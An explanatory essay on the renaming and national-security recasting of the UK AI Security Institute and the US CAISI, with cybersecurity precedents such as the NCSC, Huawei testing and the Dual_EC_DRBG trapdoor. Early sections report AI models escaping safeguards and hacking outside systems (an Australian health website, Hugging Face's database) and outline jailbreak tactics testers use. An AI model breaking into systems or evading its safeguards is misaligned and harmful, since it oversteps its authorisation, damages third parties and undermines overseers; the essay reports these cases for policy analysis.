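# Frontier AI risk as national security work in the UK and the US since 2025

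## The two institutes and how they changed, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each set up a government institute to study the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence, both called the AI Safety Institute. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it took a third name that includes "super intelligence". Over the same period both governments came to present catastrophic risk from AI mainly as a matter of national security. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the first renaming, describes the minister as having "recast" the institute, a word that also fits the American change.

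### What the institutes test

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary in 2026. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told an audience at Imperial College London that AISI's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model at the time (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*). Companies now run many frontier models as agents, which take a goal from a user and then browse, write code and operate other software with little supervision.

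An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. Testers give the model tasks, score the results and compare the scores with those of other models or people. The AI Security Institute, for instance, compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The institute measured this gap, but others still have to decide whether it is tolerable.

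Under pre-deployment access, a developer lets outside testers use a model before the public can, which leaves time to fix what the testers find. CAISI has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as covering tests both before and after release.

Testers' work includes probing safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer may train a chatbot to refuse when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, and may add a second program that reads the chatbot's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A tester then tries to get the answer anyway by rephrasing the request, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces or presenting it as fiction.

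### Three catastrophic risks

Most of the institutes' work on catastrophe concerns three dangers. One is that AI will help people make biological or chemical weapons. For example, a malicious person with little laboratory training might not know why a culture keeps dying, and a model might give the advice an experienced microbiologist would. People can also find dangerous knowledge in textbooks and through search engines, so a model's ability to recite it says little about how much danger the model adds. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other sources alone.

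The second danger is cyber-attack, and there are now real examples. In November 2026 an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions forced some of its services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The authorities were still investigating and had not yet identified the attackers, so how much the AI contributed remains uncertain.

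Loss of control, the hardest of the three to picture, means that AI systems act outside what their operators authorised, in ways the operators cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* recounts a small instance that came to light in September 2026, in which an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The catastrophic version would be the same type of failure in a system that people could no longer shut down or whose actions they could not undo.

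These categories overlap. OpenAI has admitted that a combination of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached its production database. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* lists the case among several in which agents broke into outside systems on their own. The breach was both a cyber-attack and a loss of control. A government can file research on such events under either heading, so it is risky to infer from a change of headings that a line of work has ended.

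### Founding and powers

The UK and US governments announced their institutes around the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British institute, AISI, was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry then less than a year old, and had no statute of its own. The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* notes. NIST is part of the Commerce Department. It works on measurement and technical standards and publishes voluntary AI guidelines for companies.

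Neither institute could approve or ban a model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, compares this with car safety in the United States, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the new US institute. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), agreements remained voluntary after the institute was renamed.

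The British position was much the same three years later. When Narayan announced new AI security plans in October 2026, he told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he could not compel them to comply. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, complained to ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether AISI is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

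AISI's testing depends on consent, so it can stop if that consent is withdrawn. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. UK ministers had to negotiate with Washington and the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* confirms that AISI was testing American models again by 12 October.

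### The changes in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK and the US announce their AI Safety Institutes around the Bletchley summit. |
| 14 February 2025 | Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renames the UK body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the US body will become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
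| June 2026 | President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified assessment of the cyber capabilities of AI models. |
| 22 July 2026 | The UK government announces that AISI will move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump signs an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. |
| Between 29 September and 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). |

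People disagreed from the start about how much the name changes mattered. Kyle said in Munich that the UK institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the beginning. In the US, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as more or less unchanged, while Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break. Both American assessments date from the time of the announcement, before the renamed centre had done anything.

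The second American renaming followed from Trump's order of 29 September, which is titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows. Researchers already used the term for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "SI" covers the same technologies that US statute already calls artificial intelligence. These are machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including programs that recommend films. Officials also had 60 days to propose a possible new federal definition, as TechRadar's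 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. The order did not itself change which systems the centre examines.

NIST modified *Super intelligence* (2017), its general web page on AI, on 30 September, the day after the order. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in a Reuters report that CNA carried, so the renaming took place within two weeks of the order. The centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the task list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

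### Where the two bodies sit at the end of 2026

CAISI formally remains part of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department, but it is less clear who directs it in practice. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. All of these reports rest on unnamed sources, and none describes the centre leaving the Commerce Department.

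The centre is also small and has no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. In October 2026 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, began a 120-day review of AI risks and the federal response, so the arrangement may change again early in 2027.

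Burnham abolished DSIT on taking office in July 2026 and shared out its functions. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a Cabinet Office fact sheet of 22 July, gives responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* also places AISI there. The enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took telecoms, online safety and disinformation. October reports that mention DCMS and AISI together are about joint work on incidents involving AI agents, and Infosecurity Magazine lists the two as separate bodies.

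The only contrary evidence is AISI's own website, which still described the institute as part of DSIT at the end of November 2026. The website was most likely out of date, since the July announcement left DSIT with no functions. The Cabinet Office and the new business and science department also jointly published the text of Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

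The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, and its prominence grew over the autumn. In October the government promised it an extra £120 million. On 30 November Burnham had the institute publish a letter in which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned him that AI companies are increasingly using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that on the same day Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

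By December 2026, the British institute had more money and was closer to the centre of government than when it dropped "safety" from its name. The American institute's top post was vacant and its chain of command was uncertain. These facts don't show whether the recast changed the institutes' work. That depends on whether they continued testing for weapons, cyber-attack and loss of control, and on what happened to cooperation with other governments, the publication of results, and work on societal harms such as bias, manipulation, unhealthy reliance on chatbots and damage to rights. Any difference between 2024 and 2026 is also weak evidence that the recast caused it, because in those years each country changed its head of government, and the models grew far more capable and began to break into other people's computers.

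## Setting the remit: what the new mandates kept, added and left out

No statute sets either institute's remit. The remits come from policy papers, letters and press statements, which the two governments can replace whenever they like. Comparing the documents from before and after the 2025 changes shows what each government intended.

The UK's baseline is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Conservative government of the time presented to Parliament. It gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Its tests would cover four areas:

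- help for malicious people, in fields such as cyber-crime, biology, chemistry and mass disinformation
- harm to society, such as manipulation, loss of privacy and discrimination
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control, including whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene.

The American baseline is much thinner. The US Department of Commerce based its 2024 strategic vision for the institute on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination.

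On 24 February 2025, ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) explained the new British remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), made much the same case. In the US, Lutnick listed six tasks for CAISI in his statement of 3 June. Seven weeks later, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) named CAISI as leader or partner in about fifteen actions, all of them recommendations to federal agencies.

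The table compares each function with the earlier texts. The 2024 US vision was so general that "kept" in the two US columns means only that the institute already did work of that type.

| Function | UK: Kyle, February 2025 | US: Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | US: Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Kept | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept, with nuclear, radiological and explosive weapons also named |
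| Loss of control | Kept, as risks "from the models themselves" | Not mentioned | Added, as research on AI control |
| Testing safeguards | Not mentioned | Kept, as a search for vulnerabilities | Kept, as research on robustness to attack |
| Foreign and adversaries' AI systems | Added: models "wherever they come from" | Added: capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | Kept, with Chinese censorship and intelligence on foreign projects added |
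| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Added, with a new team on criminal misuse | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for CAISI |
| Societal harms | Bias dropped; manipulation and privacy not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned for CAISI, apart from Chinese censorship |
| Guidelines and standards | Not mentioned | Kept, as voluntary standards | Kept, with guidance for agencies' own tests added |
| Informing the public and outside researchers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Kept in part, through twice-yearly meetings with researchers |
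| Work with other governments | Kept, as sharing research with allies | Added: resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation | Not mentioned for CAISI |

Much of the British work could continue because the government changed what it meant by "security". In 2023 it defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and tampering, and AI safety as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. A terrorist getting help from a chatbot was therefore a safety problem. In 2025 Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country, so he could move the work on weapons and cyber-attack unchanged to the new heading.

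Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding paper supports this for weapons and cyber-attack but not for bias, since the 2023 list of things to test included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. His letter to Onwurah described the change more accurately by using the future tense, saying that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech.

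A ministerial letter also doesn't show everything an institute does. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broader than Kyle's list of threats. It also says that it develops and tests mitigations, which Kyle left out.

The two countries treated loss of control differently. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that models could be dangerous without any malicious user. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The words "such as" leave the list open, but loss of control was still largely hypothetical in June 2025, so it is hard to class as a demonstrable risk. The Action Plan then restored part of the subject by recommending that CAISI join the Defense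 Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, in a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It gave the reason that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Researchers could study loss of control under either mandate, but they would have to justify the work differently in the US.

### The reasons for the recast

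Kyle gave Parliament an economic reason and a technical one: Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without dealing with its risks, and the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also thought the new name better reflected what the public expects of such a body. Lutnick, by contrast, complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, and he promised innovators relief from both. In the same statement, however, he kept national security as the standard that commercial systems must meet.

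The best argument for recasting the American centre is political survival. CAISI outlived the administration that created it, although Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions" and that he wanted to make the centre permanent, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported him but wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Republican might have found it harder to propose such a bill for a body with "safety" in its name, though there is no way to check.

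A second argument for the new name is that a body presenting itself as part of national security should find it easier to get secret information. Someone who tests whether a model can help make nerve agents has to know which steps are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Threat intelligence (information about what hostile groups are trying to do) is also mostly secret. The argument is sound, but the UK government had already made it in 2023, when it wrote that only governments could run such evaluations and promised that the institute would draw on defence and security expertise. It supports housing the work in government more clearly than it supports changing the name.

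Supporters can also argue that a small institute does better with a narrower mission. Kyle narrowed AISI's mission, at least on paper, by giving work on bias to other teams in his department, but CAISI's mission grew. The Action Plan gave it a part in developing standards for high-security data centres, protecting AI companies from insider threats, planning for AI incidents and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

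### What securitization theory predicts

In international relations theory, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that an issue becomes a security issue through what people say and accept about it, whether or not the danger is real. The process begins when a speaker, usually an official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value. This "referent object" may be a state, a culture or the environment. The speaker then claims a right to exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a suspension of the usual rules. The theory calls this a "securitizing move", and securitization succeeds only when the audience accepts the claim.

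The three scholars were wary of the result and generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can object and bargain. Their theory suggests that recasting the two institutes around national security should bring more attention and money, but less openness and less room for issues that are hard to present as threats to the nation.

The British recast fits securitization theory only partly. The 2023 founding paper already used the language of grave threat, warning that a loss of control could have "catastrophic and permanent consequences". The biggest change was in the referent object, meaning what is said to be under threat. The paper referred to the UK and humanity, whereas Kyle referred to the country, its citizens and its democratic way of life. He asked for no exceptional powers, and companies went on submitting their models voluntarily. In the theory's terms,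 the recast was a securitizing move without emergency measures. The US came closer to such measures in June 2026, when Trump ordered a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement reported by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion article a month later, Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and competition.

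Later evidence seems to support Carson on the centre's function and Carvao on its place in the government's priorities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in the summer of 2026, cites two people familiar with the centre who said that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. But the article concludes that the administration had "sidelined" the centre.

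NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a forum of companies, universities and other groups founded in 2024, is a small counterexample to the theory. In 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and changed its scope to encourage innovation. Yet one of its six new task groups covers bias and the limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST therefore kept, at least formally, an issue that did not fit the focus on security. The practical effect is hard to judge because the consortium had published no record of its meetings or achievements.

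### Money and staff

AISI's budget fell slightly soon after the institute was renamed in February 2025, which counts against the idea that calling the work "security" attracts money. The founding paper had promised to match the 2024–25 budget of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show a continuing need. Eight months after the renaming, DSIT (2025) published a plan that gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The department described this as funding to "maintain current operations", but it amounts to a 9 per cent cut followed by a freeze, and inflation would reduce its real value further.

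The big increase came in October 2026, when the government pledged an extra £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, but spread over the three financial years from April 2027, it would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. The pledge came twenty months after the renaming and followed security incidents during testing that involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as the background. The incidents are a more natural explanation for the increase than the new name. The same package gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative and £70 million to a centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities, so other bodies received much of the new security money.

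American funding has hardly changed. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 gives the same figure for the centre's annual allocation. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology.

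The loan also helps explain why the Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one and Transformer puts it at almost six times. At the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. The previous year's £66 million is about $89 million, or almost six times $15 million. These calculations match both ratios, but they are a reconstruction because neither outlet gives its British figure. Eight to one is the better guide to regular funding because the loan covers only two years.

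Congress may narrow the gap. Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million for CAISI, the most that House rules allowed. He proposed $100 million in a broader draft. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The staffing figures are less informative. In its early months, Britain's AI Safety Institute had "two dozen researchers". By the summer of 2026, AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, which gives no headcount for either. The ratio doesn't show how much either body grew or shrank after its mandate changed.

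### Four checks and the problem of attribution

Mandates and budgets can mislead when read alone. An institute may go on with work that its minister has stopped mentioning, or receive a task and no one to do it. The comparison of the two countries from here on therefore uses four checks for each area of work:

1. **Written mandate:** whether an official text assigns the task to the body.
2. **Resources:** whether the body has the money, staff, computing power and access to models that the task needs.
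3. **Output:** what tests, research and advice it produces. Some of this may be classified, so a lack of publications is weak evidence that work has stopped.
4. **Effect on decisions:** whether a company repaired or delayed a model, or a government acted, because of the work.

In mid-2026 CAISI had a long mandate and little money. It was still testing models, but Transformer found that it played only a peripheral part in the administration's decisions on export controls for two Anthropic models and on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Assessing the centre therefore takes more than one check, because its mandate alone suggests more power than it had, and those decisions alone might suggest that it had stopped work.

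Even when a check shows a change, the recasting may not have caused it, because a new administration brings its own policies and dislikes. The White House removed CAISI's director after four days in April 2026, and Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, his former employer. That could have happened even if the body had still been called the AI Safety Institute. The British comparison also spans a change of government, from the Conservatives, who wrote the 2023 paper, to Labour, which wrote the 2025 texts.

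Stronger models may have caused both the recast and the changes that followed it. Kyle gave rising capabilities as a reason for the new focus. More testing for cyber-attack after 2025 might therefore be a response to models that had become better at hacking, and might have happened whatever the institutes were called. A developer that grants or withdraws access also changes what the institutes can produce, even if their mandates stay the same.

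Timing, official explanations and comparison between the two countries help to separate these causes. There is a strong case that the recast caused a change when a minister announced the change with the new name and gave the name's purpose as the reason. AISI's exclusion of bias meets that standard, but the £120 million of October 2026 does not. CAISI's work on adversaries' AI falls in between. Lutnick announced it with the new name, but an administration so concerned with competition from China would probably have ordered it anyway.

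## Choosing a home for the work: what cybersecurity shows

Years before the UK and the US had AI institutes, each had to decide who should protect the public from insecure computers. Many of the leading experts worked for GCHQ in the UK and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the US, signals-intelligence agencies that intercept foreign communications and break into foreign systems. These agencies know what skilled attackers can do, but they also exploit the kinds of weaknesses they would have to help remove. The UK put its public cybersecurity body inside GCHQ, while the US divided the work between the NSA and civilian bodies, including NIST, which is now CAISI's parent.

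### From CESG to the National Cyber Security Centre

Until 2016, GCHQ protected information through its Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG). In *Organising a Government for Cyber*, Hannigan (2019) describes CESG as a kind of consultant to government departments, with limited powers and a mixed reputation. Hannigan ran GCHQ when the government replaced CESG, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. He admits that many GCHQ staff saw a posting to CESG as a step backwards, because gathering intelligence was the glamorous work.

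Meanwhile, about 15 departments, agencies and law enforcement bodies each claimed a key role in cybersecurity. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained to Hannigan and to the chancellor, George Osborne, that companies were getting confusing advice from too many places. Officials considered housing the bodies together under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time, which would have left each department in control of its own staff. Ministers wanted more than that, and chose GCHQ because it had the experts and the secret data, and because foreign intelligence agencies would share information with it more readily than with a new civil service body.

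The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began work in October 2016. It absorbed CESG and the national computer emergency response team, as well as a cyber threat assessment unit and the cyber advisers of MI5, the domestic security service. By early 2019 it had about 740 staff.

The centre needed a public face because most of the computers at risk were outside government. Martin (2016), its first chief executive, told an American conference that most successful attacks were unsophisticated and that organisations could defend against them. But small businesses could follow the centre's advice only if they could see it. HM Government's *Prospectus Introducing the National Cyber Security Centre* (2016) quotes Osborne's promise that the centre would draw on GCHQ's "necessarily secret" expertise and still have "a strong public face". Martin called the choice of GCHQ deliberate and admitted that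 public work was "not always comfortable" for people from the secret world. According to Out-Law's *National Cyber Security Centre complementing GCHQ efforts to address UK's cyber risk*, Jeremy Fleming, a later director of GCHQ, thought GCHQ would have found the same work "deeply challenging" to do itself.

The centre published more than one would expect from CESG's history. Martin told the conference that a trial of email checks had stopped someone who was sending 58,000 malicious messages a day from a fake government tax-refund address. Websites imitating British government brands had stayed online for a median of 49 hours, and automated takedown requests had cut that to five hours. These are the organisation's own figures. Martin also promised UK Parliament a fully public annual review.

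It is harder to say whether people trusted the centre. Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence analyst, had leaked NSA and GCHQ documents in 2013, and some in government worried that companies would avoid a body inside GCHQ. Hannigan writes that industry was "universally in favour", but he gives no survey or other measure to support this. He is franker about accountability, which he calls a work in progress. The centre's chief executive reports to the director of GCHQ, who reports to the foreign secretary. At the time of Hannigan's paper, a Cabinet Office minister answered to Parliament for cyber strategy and a separate committee oversaw the secret work.

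GCHQ also resisted suggestions that the NCSC should become a regulator. Hannigan argued that companies share less with a body that can punish them. The same reasoning could support AISI's lack of legal powers. But the NCSC could advise the regulators of banks, power companies and other industries, and the UK has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI.

### Testing Huawei's equipment

The NCSC also supervised an arrangement that resembles AI evaluation, in which a company gave its products to security-cleared testers and the public received a yearly summary. British telecoms operators had bought equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government wanted to manage the risk to national security. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the equipment and its source code. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, as the *Huawei Cyber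 Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) explains.

Several safeguards were meant to make up for that ownership. The testers held British security clearances, and the NCSC set their technical work. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, checked the centre's work. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and in 2020 found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

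The HCSEC Oversight Board's published conclusions became steadily less reassuring. In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board told the National Security Adviser that the risks from Huawei had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18 it offered "only limited assurance". In March 2019 it reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, in what Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the most detailed public expression of concern by any national government up to then.

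The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the report "confirms" that there were no backdoors (hidden means of access) in its technology. This overstated the board's view, which concerned the cause of the defects and did not rule out backdoors. Badly written code can also let in attackers from any country.

Publishing the defects did not get them fixed quickly. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* describes limited progress a year after the board had identified them, although the board still thought it could manage the risks. By then ministers had already decided Huawei's future in Britain's 5G networks. In January 2020 they allowed it a restricted part, but in July, after new American sanctions limited its access to chips, they told operators to stop buying its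 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The NCSC had advised that it could no longer be confident of assessing products built with replacement parts. Testing therefore influenced the decision, but the sanctions prompted the ban, rather than any defect found in Banbury.

### NIST, the NSA and a suspect standard

NIST writes encryption standards for the US government's unclassified systems, and companies around the world adopt them. NIST acknowledges that a 2002 law directs it to consult the NSA. In 2006 it published a standard with four ways of generating random-looking numbers, two of which came from the NSA. One of those two, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG), caused the trouble. Computers make encryption keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can break most of the encryption that relies on them.

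The generator uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve, and a secret number *s* that changes at every step. It calculates the points *sQ* and *sP*, then uses one coordinate of *sQ* to produce its output and one coordinate of *sP* as the next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the constants made *P* = *dQ* and kept *d* secret. They can observe an output, work back to the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, this gives them the next secret number, and they can predict all later output. The generator discards a few bits of each output, but an attacker can try all the possible values.

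The NSA supplied the constants. Researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard, and in 2006 others showed that the output was not random enough. Discarding more bits would have fixed this and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST agreed. NIST added a method for choosing new constants, but products had to include the original ones to pass its certification tests. More than 50 certified products or components contained the generator, though few people may have used it, because many experts already distrusted it.

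In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised against using a random number generator suspected of having such a weakness, and it withdrew its support the following April, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). NIST also asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how it made standards. The committee consulted seven experts and published *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). It said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". To do this, NIST would need to hire more cryptographers and seek changes to its required consultation with the NSA wherever that hindered independent work.

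The harshest verdict came from one of the seven experts, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, not from the committee. He thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a trapdoor, and he wrote that NIST "failed to exercise independent judgment", though he believed it had acted in good faith. NIST's staff told the panel that they had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether a standard ought to include an algorithm that could have one. Another of the experts, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, felt that they were probably too hard on themselves.

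NIST had good reason to consider the NSA's advice, which had improved earlier standards. In the 1970s the NSA strengthened part of the Data Encryption Standard against attack, and it later corrected a widely used algorithm for checking that data is unaltered. But it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the Data Encryption Standard easier to break. NIST needed enough experts of its own to tell the good advice from the bad, but in 2006 it relied on the NSA's word.

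### Whether to disclose or keep a software flaw

An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in a widely used program can tell the maker, who can then repair it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. The UK and US governments both weigh these choices through what they call an equities process.

The White House published the American rules on disclosing software flaws in November 2017, after criticism that serious attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, officials from several departments, including civilian ones, consider each flaw, and the NSA provides the secretariat. An agency with a strong interest in keeping flaws secret therefore administers the process, though it doesn't decide alone.

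GCHQ published the British process a year later and said that it does not disclose every flaw. A panel of technical experts from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence examines each case first, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the agencies' use of surveillance powers. An Equity Board can then consider it. According to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, the board's chair usually comes from the NCSC, and the NCSC's chief executive heads the committee above it. The commissioner's staff sat in on one board meeting that year.

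The British process therefore gives senior positions to people whose job is defence, but they still work for GCHQ. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, written for a group of technology companies, objects that almost all the decision-makers come from the intelligence community and that no one represents industry or the public. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that if the NCSC were separate, the agencies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). He is probably right that a separate NCSC would see fewer flaws. But outsiders can't tell how often the defenders prevail, since the flaws that GCHQ keeps are secret.

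The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what can happen when an agency keeps a software flaw secret and then loses control of it. EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft issued a fix in mid-March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool online. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment. The British and American governments later blamed North Korea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the flaw had been stolen from the NSA, which has not publicly confirmed this. Tech Monitor quotes his call for governments to report flaws rather than "stockpile, sell, or exploit" them.

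WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of devices and disrupted another 46, some of which had switched off their own systems as a precaution. (Tripwire's *WannaCry Affected 34% of NHS Trusts in England, Investigation Finds* gives 81, but the audit office's breakdown adds up to 80.) It also infected 603 other health organisations, including 595 general practices. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000.

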